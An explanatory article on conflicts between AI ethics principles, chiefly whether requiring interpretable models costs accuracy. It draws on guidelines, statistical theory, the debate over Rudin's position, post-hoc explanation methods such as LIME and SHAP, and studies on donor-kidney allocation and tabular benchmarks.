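# Trade-offs between AI principles: understandability, accuracy and how they are weighed in context

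## Principles for trustworthy AI and why they come into conflict

AI principles are general demands on artificial intelligence systems, such as fairness, privacy or transparency. Governments, companies and professional bodies publish them in ethics guidelines, and some have been written into law. A system is trustworthy in this sense if it meets these demands in a way that other people can verify. Such guidelines multiplied from 2017 onwards. Most are voluntary, and most do not specify what an organisation should do when a system cannot meet every demand at once.

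The Australian Government's *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019) is typical in length and content. It has eight entries:

- Human, societal and environmental wellbeing: AI systems ought to be good for people, for society as a whole and for the natural world.
- Human-centred values: they should respect human rights, diversity and individual autonomy.
- Fairness: they should be inclusive and accessible, and should not discriminate unfairly.
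- Privacy protection and security: they should respect privacy rights and keep data secure.
- Reliability and safety: they should work reliably for their intended purpose.
- Transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when AI significantly affects them or is dealing with them, and to learn the key factors behind an outcome.
- Contestability: people whom a system significantly affects should have a timely way to challenge its use or its results.
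- Accountability: identifiable people should answer for a system's outcomes, and humans should be able to oversee it.

Accuracy is not a separate principle. The government placed it under reliability and safety, next to reproducibility, and did not rank the eight principles against each other. The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) has since replaced these principles, which described what a system should be like, with six practices for organisations: decide who is accountable, understand impacts, manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. In a 2025 survey that the guidance cites, 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI, but only 29% had put the relevant practices in place.

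Published lists of AI principles closely resemble each other. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, reported that at least 84 initiatives had issued one and that many of the lists are close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. Canca (2020), in *Operationalizing AI Ethics Principles*, counted over 100 sets and grouped the principles under three headings. Respect for autonomy made up 25–30% of the principles, avoiding harm and doing good 32–34%, and justice 36–41%, with little variation between industries or regions. The overlap may mean less than it seems to. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, pointed out that different groups could have reached the same values independently, or could have read the same papers and built on each other's work.

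### Accuracy, interpretability and related terms

People use the terms transparency, interpretability and explainability loosely. Witnesses who gave evidence for the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's report *AI in the UK* (2018) sometimes used them as if they were interchangeable. An imaginary lender with two ways of judging loan applications helps to distinguish them.

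The first is a points-based scorecard. An applicant gets 30 points for three years in the same job, 25 for two years without a missed payment and 20 for low debts, and the lender approves anyone with 55 or more. The second is a large neural network. It passes several hundred facts about the applicant through many layers of arithmetic, using millions of numerical weights set during training, and produces a probability of default.

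Accuracy is how often, or how closely, a model's outputs match the outcomes its makers want it to predict. If the scorecard is correct for 800 of 1,000 past borrowers and the network for 830, the network is more accurate on those borrowers. These totals do not show which mistakes each model makes, such as turning away good borrowers or accepting bad ones.

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model turns inputs into outputs. The scorecard is highly interpretable. When an applicant with a steady job and low debts who missed a payment last year scores 50, anyone with the points table can add up the score and see why the lender refused. An engineer can print out every weight in the network and still not understand how it reached its decision. A model whose workings people cannot follow is called a black-box model. The network is a black box because it is complex,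 but the scorecard would also be one to applicants if the lender kept the points table secret.

Explainability is the degree to which someone can give a person reasons for an output, whether those reasons come from the model's own structure or from a separate method (official definitions vary). For the scorecard, the reasons are the points. For the network, the lender needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has been built. A program might change one fact about the applicant at a time, record how the predicted risk changes, and report that the missed payment mattered most. This describes how the network behaves around one case, but doesn't make the network itself easier to follow.

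Transparency is broader and means disclosing appropriate information about a system to the people it affects. A lender is transparent when it tells applicants that software scores them, which data it uses and whom to contact. It could also publish the software's source code, but the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence heard that code alone will not necessarily show why a system made a particular decision.

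Understandability is whether a particular person grasps what the system did and why. Interpretability and explainability are means to it, but neither guarantees it. An applicant who reads the points table and still wrongly believes that a postcode caused the rejection has not understood the decision, however simple the scorecard is. The statistician David Spiegelhalter told the committee that giving "everybody everything" could be actively unhelpful, because people need information they can get hold of, make some sense of and criticise.

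### Why a list of principles does not decide cases

Whittlestone and colleagues gave three reasons why principles alone cannot guide decisions, drawing on decades of debate about the same problem in medical ethics.

One difficulty with AI principles is that they tend to lose supporters as they become specific enough to use. Nearly every list calls for AI to serve the social good or benefit humanity, and nearly everyone can agree to that because it commits them to very little. People with opposed politics could all claim to be doing it. A pledge not to develop technology for autonomous weapons rules something out, and outsiders can hold a company to it, but it applies to a single sector and has many opponents.

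Groups also interpret the same principle differently. Two people may both want fairness but disagree, on political grounds, about what it consists of. They may also agree on what the principles mean but weigh them differently. Whittlestone and colleagues suggested, as an illustration rather than a finding, that more individualist cultures might value personal privacy more highly than collectivist ones do. Mittelstadt argued that concepts such as fairness and dignity have several defensible meanings, and that these differences become apparent only when someone has to turn the word into a requirement for an actual system. Each requirement therefore needs a justification beyond agreement on the word. There is also no universally accepted ranking to use when two requirements conflict.

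The remaining reason is that principles conflict in concrete cases. Whittlestone and colleagues took their example from the Lords committee, which had declared it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could have a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. A system might diagnose a disease more accurately than doctors do, yet make decisions that nobody can fully explain. Using it could save lives, but the committee's rule as worded would forbid a hospital to use it, however large the benefit. The duty to use technology for people's benefit then conflicts with the duty to keep it intelligible. Whittlestone and colleagues thought that in some situations the benefit might be large enough, and the accuracy reliable enough, for everyone who used the system to accept it without a complete explanation.

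Their evidence that such systems existed was slight, consisting of one 2018 study on forecasting outcomes for patients with disorders of consciousness. The example's reasoning still holds, but it does not show how often hospitals face the conflict.

The committee acknowledged elsewhere in its report that simple models such as decision trees are easier to understand, while deep neural networks can be more accurate, given the right data. It wanted regulators in safety-critical fields to be able to insist on more transparent forms of AI "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy". It also accepted that its rule might delay some uses of deep neural networks until somebody found a solution. The committee chose to favour explanation, but it did not provide a way to tell when the resulting loss of accuracy or delay becomes too great.

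The UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) warned that too much emphasis on transparency could deter the use of AI in medicine and so deny patients an important part of their care. The health department added that many of the most important medical applications, including diagnostics, would rely on deep learning. It preferred techniques that explain a system's results without exposing its internal workings, such as counterfactuals, which state what would have had to be different for the system to reach another result, and accounts of how much weight an algorithm gives to each input. Much of the dispute therefore depends on what counts as a "satisfactory" explanation. A hospital may be able to have both an accurate system and an explanation if a counterfactual is good enough, but it may not if a doctor must be able to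 follow the model's own steps.

Canca's distinction between core and instrumental principles can make some of these conflicts less serious. Autonomy, avoiding harm and justice are core principles, valuable in themselves. Explainability, transparency and privacy are instrumental, meaning that people value them because they protect the core principles, and an organisation can replace one with another where the substitute serves the same purpose. On this view, there is no deep dilemma when explainability does not suit a given use. The diagnostic case is harder because both sides involve core values. An explanation helps a patient give informed consent and helps a doctor catch errors, while accuracy prevents harm. Canca concedes that principles cannot settle a conflict between core principles, and recommends that the organisation then call in people trained in ethical theory.

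### Strict trade-offs and contingent tensions

Whittlestone and colleagues use "tension" for any conflict, real or apparent, in which it seems necessary to give up one value to realise another. Some tensions are strict trade-offs, in which more of one value always means less of the other. They argue that many more are contingent, meaning that they arise from current technology or the way society is organised and may ease when either changes.

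The Nuffield Foundation's *Ethical and Societal Implications of Data and AI*, a longer study by the same team, makes finer distinctions, separating true dilemmas from dilemmas in practice and false dilemmas. Its example of a true dilemma is Antigone, who in Greek tragedy has a duty to bury her brother and a duty to obey the king, and cannot fulfil one without breaking the other. A dilemma in practice comes from limits of technique, time or money. A false dilemma is one that somebody has failed to examine, as when a company announces that it must sacrifice privacy without having studied other ways to reach its goal.

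Accuracy and transparency are the study's main example of a dilemma in practice. The most accurate algorithm for a task will generally be more complex and so harder to make intelligible, but the two ideals are not inherently incompatible. By contrast, mathematicians have shown that certain definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. The team wrote that it was an open empirical question how far anyone has to trade accuracy for transparency.

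Strict trade-offs and contingent tensions need different remedies. A strict trade-off requires a choice, which Whittlestone and colleagues regard as political. Cost-benefit analysis can inform that choice, but it often involves hidden value judgements, so the people with a stake in the outcome need a say. A contingent tension requires better tools or institutions, and funding research may make the choice unnecessary. If an organisation mistakes a contingent tension for a strict trade-off, it gives up something it could have kept. If it makes the opposite mistake, it may postpone the choice while waiting for a solution that is impossible.

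A hospital that must decide this year has only this year's methods, so it has to choose even if the tension is contingent rather than strict. The alternative is to delay using the technology, as the Lords committee proposed for unexplainable neural networks, but then patients who would have benefited in the meantime go without it. Whittlestone and colleagues treat this as a separate tension, between short-term and long-term interests. They suggest that organisations use the technology where the sacrifice is fairly unproblematic while researchers work on the remaining cases.

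It is rarely obvious in advance which kind of tension one faces. For accuracy and interpretability, one can at least test this directly by building the best interpretable model one can for a task and comparing its errors with those of the best model of any kind.

### What context covers

An organisation could answer that test completely and still not know which model to use, because a loss of two percentage points of accuracy may be trivial in one use and intolerable in another. For this reason, almost everyone who writes about these conflicts says that the answer depends on context. In *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024) say that context includes the purpose of the system, the groups of people it affects, and how well people need to understand its outputs. It should also include the consequences of an error.

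Whether explainability matters at all can depend on a system's purpose. Canca compares a system that helps judges set bail and parole with one that optimises energy use in a car. Explainability is crucial in the first case because the judge and the defendant both need to engage with the risk score and check it for bias. In the second, drivers need to know about results and safety, and developers need rigorous tests, but nobody gains much from knowing how the software arrived at a fuel setting. If explainability would make the car's system less accurate or less safe, Canca would not prioritise it.

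AI systems differ in how much is at stake for the people they affect, and in whether those people chose the system. In *Explaining AI decisions part 2*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says that organisations should, as a first step, select which explanations to give by considering the field of use, the particular use and the impact on the individual. Chris Reed, a law professor who gave evidence to the Lords committee, would require transparency where fundamental rights are at risk. Elsewhere, Reed argued, a system that nobody can explain in advance might be acceptable, provided that society gains significantly and those who lose out can receive compensation.

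Equally accurate systems can cause different harms, depending on the errors they make. A lender loses money when it wrongly approves a loan, but the applicant bears the loss when it wrongly refuses one. The Australian Government advises organisations to estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, and to consider the consequences of not deploying the system. Its guidance also shows that the same software can carry different risks in different contexts. A chatbot that answers simple questions during business hours under staff supervision is low-risk, but the risks grow if it answers more complex questions around the clock without supervision.

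The contextual factor most specific to the conflict between accuracy and understandability is who needs to understand what. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence observed that the owner of a self-driving car may ask why it took a certain route, whereas an investigator needs far more detailed information about why the same car crashed. The Australian principles similarly distinguish users, who need to know what a system is doing and why, from those who certify it, who need its processes and input data. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* separates six types of explanation, which cover the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for the system, which data went into the decision, and what the organisation has done about fairness, about safety and performance, and about the system's impact. Explaining the reasons for a decision depends most directly on whether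 anyone can follow the model. A lender with a black-box network can still tell a refused applicant which data it used and whom to ask for a human review.

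## How requiring an interpretable model can reduce accuracy

Requiring a model to be interpretable can reduce accuracy because it leaves a learning program fewer models to choose from. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) analysed the requirement this way in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. They assumed only that somebody can sort the candidate models into interpretable and uninterpretable ones for a given task and audience, without looking at the training data. They did not try to define interpretability, since researchers disagree about what it means.

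### The price of interpretability

A learning program starts with a set of candidate models, H. H might contain every decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) up to some large size, or every neural network with a given layout. A model's error is the probability that it gives the wrong output for a new case. Ideally, the program would pick the model in H with the lowest error.

Suppose that a regulator accepts only interpretable models, such as trees with at most ten questions. These form a subset S of H, and the program now has to choose from S. The following inequality always holds:

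lowest error in S ≥ lowest error in H

The most accurate model in S, the set of interpretable models, also belongs to the full set H, so the best model in H must be at least as accurate. The difference between the two is the accuracy lost by requiring interpretability, which can be zero but never negative. The same reasoning applies to any restriction on H, even one unrelated to interpretability, such as a ban on trees with an odd number of questions.

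How much accuracy is lost by requiring an interpretable model depends on which models come close to the most accurate one. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often describe the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines the Rashomon set as all the models in a given class whose error is at most a chosen margin above the lowest error. With a margin of 0.01, the set contains every model whose error rate is within one percentage point of the lowest.

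Requiring an interpretable model reduces accuracy by more than the margin only if this set contains no interpretable model, which is also how *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) describes the trade-off. The imaginary lender's scorecard was wrong for 20% of past borrowers and its neural network for 17%. If these are the best models of their kinds, requiring interpretability reduces accuracy by three percentage points, and a lender who would accept a loss of only one point faces a trade-off. However, the lender may have built a poor scorecard. Finding one inaccurate interpretable model does not establish a trade-off, because a more accurate one may exist.

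### Limited data and limited computing power

The inequality compares the best model in each set, but nobody knows which models those are, so a program picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training records. Some patterns in those records are coincidences, and the program may pick a model that fits them. The chosen model's error therefore has two parts. Approximation error is the lowest error that any model in the set could achieve. Estimation error is the extra error from choosing a model with limited data. A larger, more flexible set usually has lower approximation error, but its models can also fit more of the coincidences in the data.

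An invented example shows how the two parts can work against each other:

| | Approximation error | Estimation error with 1,000 records | Total error with 1,000 records | Estimation error with 50,000 records | Total error with 50,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable models | 12% | 1% | 13% | 0.1% | 12.1% |
| Flexible models | 10% | 4% | 14% | 0.5% | 10.5% |

Requiring an interpretable model in itself lowers accuracy by two points, regardless of the number of records. With 1,000 records, the interpretable model is still more accurate by one point, because the flexible model loses more by fitting chance patterns in the data. With 50,000 records, the flexible model is more accurate by 1.6 points.

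Statistical theory supports this pattern. The standard upper limit on estimation error rises with the flexibility of the set of models and falls with the square root of the number of records. If the estimation errors for 1,000 records shrank at exactly that rate, the two kinds of model would be equally accurate at about 2,250 records. Because the theory gives only an upper limit, a real lender could not calculate this number and would have to test both models on records not used to train either.

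Dziugaite and colleagues used this analysis to reconcile seemingly contradictory findings. Some researchers had reported that interpretable models were less accurate, and others that they were equally or more accurate. An interpretable model is less accurate when the rise in approximation error is larger than the fall in estimation error, and equally or more accurate otherwise.

Limited computing power can also make an interpretable model less accurate. Suppose a doctor wants a rule with three alternatives, such as "treat if A and B, or if C and not D, or if E and F". Computer scientists have proved that, unless a widely believed conjecture is false, no efficient method can always find an accurate rule of this form, even when one exists. The task becomes feasible if the program can write the same rule as a long list of conditions that must all be true. But with 20 yes-or-no facts about each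 patient, there are 64,000 possible conditions to choose from, and the doctor may be unable to follow the result.

Better algorithms have reduced this problem for some kinds of model. CART, a method for building decision trees that Breiman and colleagues published in 1984, chooses questions by rules of thumb and does not search for the best tree overall. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that CART rarely finds a tree in the set of accurate models, whereas newer programs can find one within seconds or minutes. If a CART tree is less accurate than a modern neural network, the older tree-building method may therefore explain more of the gap than the limits of decision trees do.

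### Noisy outcomes, tables and images

Outcomes are noisy when cases that look identical in the data turn out differently. Two borrowers may have the same income, debts and payment history, yet one loses a job and defaults. Much data about people is noisy in this way. Semenova and colleagues argue that noise tends to enlarge the set of accurate models.

Random noise in outcomes can narrow the accuracy gap between models. Suppose two models would be wrong in 5% and 10% of cases without noise, but chance reverses 20% of the outcomes. The better model is then wrong in 23% of cases (80% of its original errors remain errors, and 20% of its correct answers become errors) and the other in 26%, so the gap shrinks from five points to three. If the set of accurate models includes any model within three points of the best, the weaker model now belongs to it.

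Semenova and colleagues describe a longer chain of events. Noise makes a model's results on the training records a less reliable guide to its results on new cases. An analyst who notices this when testing models on records held back from training switches to a simpler set of candidates, in which a larger fraction of the models is close to the best. They checked this last step on 19 datasets and found that the fraction fell as decision trees became deeper or linear models used more variables. They also flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets and found that the number of accurate trees of limited depth rose, on average, with the noise. They acknowledge that the link rests mostly on such experiments rather than a tight proof, and that it may not hold for measures of error that a single extreme case can greatly affect.

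A large set of accurate models does not have to contain an interpretable one. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) identifies conditions under which it does. The most important is that every complex model has a simpler model close to it, meaning one that gives nearly the same outputs. If the set is large enough to include several complex models and all the models close to them, it must also include these simpler ones. The argument fails if no simple model is close to the complex ones. According to the paper, if several very different methods are about equally accurate on a dataset, the set of accurate models is probably large, and it is worth searching for an interpretable one.

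Images, sound and text usually differ from tables in both respects. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that image recognition labels contain almost no noise, since the correct label for a photograph of a chair is always "chair". A flexible enough model can therefore come close to zero error, and a simple model that is wrong in 10% of cases falls far outside the set of accurate models. Extra data also helps the flexible model more. When the lowest error in a set of models is near zero, estimation error can fall in proportion to the number of records instead of its square root, so 50 times as much data cuts it to a fiftieth instead of about a seventh.

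The inputs also differ in how much each one means to a person. Each column in a table of loan applications has a clear meaning, such as income or missed payments, but a single pixel or instant of a sound recording means almost nothing by itself. The model has to combine thousands of them into edges, shapes or syllables, which it represents in its own internal terms. The House of Lords committee's example of an accurate but unexplainable diagnostic system is therefore more plausible if the system reads scans than if it predicts readmission from a table of patient records.

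Factors other than noise also matter. Handwritten digits are easy to label correctly, yet almost any method recognises them well because the ten digits look so different. According to the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), more complex models tend to be more accurate when the true relationship is complex, the data covers a wide range of cases, and there is enough of it to train a complex model.

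### The DARPA chart

A much-copied picture of the trade-off comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. Its 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, asserted that there was "an inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. It stated that deep learning was often the most accurate method and the least explainable, while decision trees were the most explainable but less accurate.

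The programme's manager presented the chart to potential applicants the next day. In the slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) plotted families of methods, from neural networks to decision trees, by prediction accuracy and explainability. The chart has no numbers, and Gunning did not name a task or dataset. A heading beside it reads "Explainability (notional)", which suggests that the positions are only illustrative. Gunning used the chart again in 2017 with the same heading. Gunning and Aha reprinted it in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) without the word "notional" on the chart, although their text still described it that way.

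DARPA's documents therefore give no sign of any data behind the chart. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin reproduced it in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), a paper that became central to the debate. She objected that the chart looks like an experimental result, though nobody had generated it from data or given its axes a scale. She also asked whether anyone would think it fair to compare the 1984 CART algorithm with a 2018 deep learning model.

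DARPA used the chart to explain that it wanted to fund methods that would be more explainable without losing much accuracy. Interpretable models were one of the three approaches it suggested. But the chart is poor evidence about any particular decision, because it gives each family of methods a fixed rank, and the order can change with the amount of data and the noise in the outcomes.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

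Rudin argued that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of adding explanations to black-box ones. Rudin considers it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. When the data is a table of meaningful variables, complex and simple methods often perform about equally well.

Interpretability can improve accuracy by helping people correct the data. Rudin worked on a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York City, using records that included repair notes typed by dispatchers and accounts of cables from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Accuracy improved more when the team could see how a model worked, because this revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about it. The constraint inequality does not cover these gains, since it compares models on the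 same data.

Rudin's other arguments concern how people use a model. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, does not take into account how serious the current offence is. Judges are supposed to weigh that separately, but many may not know it is missing. A transparent model would make the omission obvious. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks have a 1% chance of mistyping each piece, independently of the others, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

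Rudin went further in 2025, writing that the trade-off "does not exist in the presence of noisy outcomes". This claim is stronger than the evidence. Semenova and colleagues, including Rudin, had shown only that noise makes a model that is both accurate and simple more likely to exist.

The disagreement is also partly about which models count as interpretable. Breiman, who believed that accuracy generally requires complexity, seems to have had only linear models and CART trees in mind. Rudin also includes optimised trees and generalised additive models, which give each variable its own curve of points and add up the results. By the same reasoning as in the constraint inequality, adding models to the interpretable set can never increase the accuracy lost by requiring an interpretable model. Someone who accepts more kinds of model as interpretable may therefore find fewer trade-offs in the same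 data.

A broad definition of interpretability helps only if the people concerned can follow the models it includes. A statistician can read an additive model with eleven curves, but a refused loan applicant may not be able to. The review *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of real policy settings that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which supports Rudin's position. But the study also found that interpretable models were not inherently more explainable, which does not.

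*Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) still describes the trade-off as contentious. It reports that sceptics accept the trade-off in theory but argue that it is seldom observed in practice, largely because there is no objective measure of interpretability. Rudin and colleagues would make exceptions for black-box models when the models are completely accurate, when nobody needs a reason for the output (as when software outlines an organ in a scan), or when there is no practical way to build an interpretable model. How often the last exception applies is an empirical question.

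### Post-hoc explanations as a way out

An organisation might hope to avoid choosing between interpretability and accuracy by keeping its black-box model and adding a post-hoc explanation. This loses no accuracy because the model does not change. For tabular data, the most common methods are feature-attribution methods, which score each input by how much it contributed to an output.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains one case at a time. It creates many slightly altered copies of the case, such as a loan applicant with a little more income or one fewer missed payment, and records the black-box model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear formula to these results, counting the copies most like the original more heavily, and the weights in that formula are the explanation.

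SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly between players. Suppose a lender's network predicts a 10% risk of default for an average applicant. The prediction rises to 18% given only this applicant's missed payment, to 14% given only their high debts, and to 30% given both. The missed payment adds 8 points if it is included first and 16 if it is included second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 12. By the same calculation, SHAP assigns the debts 8 points, which accounts for the rest of the 20-point rise. A reader who sees only the final figures cannot tell that 8 of those 20 points arise only because the two problems occur together.

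Both methods can give unstable results. LIME creates its altered copies at random, so a second run may produce different weights. The result also depends on how similar the copies have to be to the original. SHAP programs usually estimate what a network would predict without knowing an applicant's debts by filling in values from other applicants, and the choice of those applicants affects the result. With 20 inputs there are over a million combinations, so for most kinds of model the program examines only a sample. Both methods may also test the model on unrealistic cases, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job, where its behaviour reveals little about how it treats real people. *Disciplining Deliberation* notes that concerns remain about how reliable post-hoc explanations are, citing work by Adebayo and colleagues (2018) and Slack and colleagues (2020).

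An explanation can also be stable but unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes how the model reached its output. Rossberg and colleagues warn that this can happen with methods that explain a model through a simpler stand-in. Rudin's main example is an analysis of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica, which approximated the tool's scores with a linear formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. In the data, race is correlated with age and criminal history. According to Rudin, the formula could therefore have matched the scores even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history. (Whether the scores are fair to different racial groups is a separate question.)

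Rudin argues that every such explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly could replace it. This is convincing for explanations that claim to describe the whole model, but less so for narrower ones. An example is the counterfactual explanation "the lender would have approved this application if the debts had been £2,000 lower". Anyone with access to the model can check this by changing the debt figure and running the model again. The explanation correctly describes the effect of that change, but leaves out nearly everything else about how the model works.

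Explanations of image models are often incomplete in a similar way. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output, but it doesn't show how the model used them. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky for which the maps supporting "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model that the organisation chose. Rudin and colleagues compared several models of the same credit data that were about equally accurate. One relied most on an external risk rating, another on how much of their available credit people were using, and a third on the number of recent credit inquiries. Two lenders with equally accurate models could therefore give a refused applicant quite different reasons, and each lender's reasons could truly describe its own model.

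Post-hoc explanation also brings back the trade-off it was meant to avoid. Borrowers' real outcomes are noisy, so many different models may predict them about equally well, and one of those may be simple. A trained network's outputs don't have this noise, because the same application normally gets the same score every time. If the network is complicated, few simple models will match it closely, and simpler explanations will usually be less faithful. A lender may therefore find a scorecard that predicts defaults as well as its network does, but not one that accurately explains the network.

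## How much accuracy interpretability costs when measured

Researchers estimate the accuracy lost to interpretability by building interpretable and black-box models for the same task and comparing their errors on cases left out of the training data. They overestimate the loss if the interpretable model is poorly built and underestimate it if the black-box model is. The estimate also depends on which models they count as interpretable and how they score errors.

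### Allocating donor kidneys

Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States are never transplanted. Procurement organisations offer each kidney to compatible patients in order of priority, and a kidney that many of them turn down can deteriorate before anyone accepts it. An organisation that expects this can offer the kidney out of sequence, but this passes over patients with higher priority. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built models to help with this choice by predicting whether a patient will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They trained the models on about 100,000 kidneys and tested them on 21,574 others.

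The researchers assigned a penalty of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the official sequence and 0.5 to needlessly taking an easily placed one out of it. If p is the probability that someone accepts the kidney within 100 offers, the expected penalty is 1 − p for keeping it in the sequence and 0.5p for taking it out. Keeping it in therefore has the lower expected penalty when p is above two-thirds.

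Two interpretable models estimate p. One is a decision tree built with CART, and the other is a set of 80 if-then rules taken from a random forest, a black-box model that averages many trees. Each rule has a 99% confidence interval for p, and it recommends an action only if the whole interval lies on one side of two-thirds. For kidneys with a very poor quality score, damaged blood vessels and scarring in more than 20% of their filtering units, the tree's interval runs from 3.2% to 6.7%, so the tree recommends going out of sequence. If the two models disagree, or neither recommends anything, the system defers the decision. In practice an expert would decide these cases, but the study used XGBoost, a black-box method that combines many small trees, in place of the expert.

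Explicit rules settled 93.5% of the decisions. The combined system classified 80.2% of the kidneys correctly, against 81.5% for XGBoost alone, but its average decision cost was 9.1% higher. The cost gap is larger because most of the extra errors left a hard-to-place kidney in the official sequence, which has a higher decision cost than the opposite error. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would see a gap of 1.3 percentage points and could underestimate the loss from using the rules.

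The extra cost was unevenly spread. For 79.4% of the kidneys, both interpretable models recommended the same action, and the average cost was only 4.8% above XGBoost's. For another 14.2%, just one of them made a recommendation, and the cost was 20% to 28% higher, which accounted for about two-thirds of the total extra cost. Passing these kidneys to XGBoost as well would remove that part of the cost, but explicit rules would then decide only 79.4% of cases. An organisation can therefore choose which cases to decide by explicit rules and which to pass to XGBoost.

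The test data also included 2,738 kidneys that went unused despite reasonable quality scores. The combined system flagged 1,920 of them for out-of-sequence placement, and XGBoost flagged 2,079, or 159 more. Flagging a kidney does not guarantee a transplant, but the difference gives some idea of the practical effect a small accuracy gap can have.

Accuracy here means agreement with past decisions, and doctors may have been wrong to refuse some kidneys. The rules were explicit, so Pollack and colleagues could use an AI agent to compare 113 of them with published medical research. The agent proposed keeping 62, referring 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of those eight concerned acute kidney injury, which recent studies suggest need not shorten the life of a transplanted kidney. The researchers call the audit exploratory, and clinicians would have to confirm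 its proposals. If the proposals are right, a model that predicts past refusals more accurately would also repeat some outdated ones.

In the study, a model counted as interpretable if an explicit decision rule defined its predictions. A doctor could check the rule behind a single recommendation, but learning all 113 rules would take far longer, and the researchers did not test whether doctors understood them.

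### Benchmarks across many tables of data

A single task cannot show how much accuracy is usually lost by making a model interpretable. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) measured the loss on 55 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. They used a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on many artificial datasets. Given a new table of cases with known outcomes, it can predict the outcomes of further cases without being retrained.

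The researchers replaced the last stage of such a network with a weighted average of known outcomes. If the network gives equal weight to five past borrowers and two of them defaulted, the predicted risk for a new applicant is 40%, and the lender can look up all five. A nearly identical network with an ordinary, opaque last stage was right in 82.91% of cases on average. Three versions with a weighted average scored between 82.79% and 82.88%, so accuracy fell by at most 0.12 percentage points.

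However, these versions spread the weight over too many past cases for anyone to review. The researchers measured this spread with perplexity, which is 5 when the weight falls equally on five cases. In the version that averages only the nearest cases, perplexity was about 12% of the size of the training data, which would mean about 1,200 people for a lender with 10,000 past borrowers. When the researchers limited that version to five cases per prediction, accuracy fell to 81.28%, about 1.6 points below the opaque network. Users can choose any setting between these two, even after training.

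The five cases explain only the last step. The network turns each case into 512 numbers, then measures how far apart the cases are. A lender could see which past borrowers the network treated as similar to an applicant, but not why. On a diabetes dataset, the chosen neighbours had similar glucose levels and body mass index, which are known risk factors, though Miftachov and colleagues caution that this needs clinical validation. The ordinary nearest-neighbour method measures similarity directly from the columns of the table, so a person can follow the whole calculation, but it was about five points less accurate than the network-based method when both relied on a similar number of cases. The measured loss of accuracy was therefore small when only the last step was readable and much larger when the whole nearest-neighbour calculation was.

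Other interpretable methods may do better than nearest neighbours. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared nine interpretable methods on 137 datasets where the task is to predict a number, and seven on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The results show how much a measured loss of accuracy can depend on which interpretable model is used in the comparison. They do not measure the loss itself, because the study did not include a black-box model.

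When the task was to predict a number, the methods differed widely in accuracy. The most accurate were explainable boosting machines, a kind of generalised additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Plain linear regression was among the least accurate. Comparing a neural network only with linear regression will therefore often overstate the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model.

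On yes-or-no outcomes, explainable boosting machines scored slightly higher than the other methods, and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly. The remaining methods' scores overlapped so much that Billa and colleagues could not rank them. They also could not reliably predict the best method from features of a dataset such as its size or the balance between the two outcomes. An organisation with a yes-or-no task therefore has to try several interpretable models before it can say that none is accurate enough.

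Symbolic regression did especially well on small datasets, but its relative performance fell as datasets grew. Longer searches did not help, and the formulas stayed short however much data was available. The researchers think the method's strict preference for short formulas kept it from capturing finer patterns. This fits the theory that restricting the set of models reduces accuracy most when there is enough data to train a flexible one.

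Interpretable methods can also need more computing time, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax". Programs that search for the best small decision tree took about 100 times as long as ordinary tree-building methods, but produced trees that had far fewer branches and were almost as accurate. The final training run for each model had a limit of 300 seconds on one processor core, so for many organisations the extra time would be a few minutes. It matters more to those that have to retrain models constantly.

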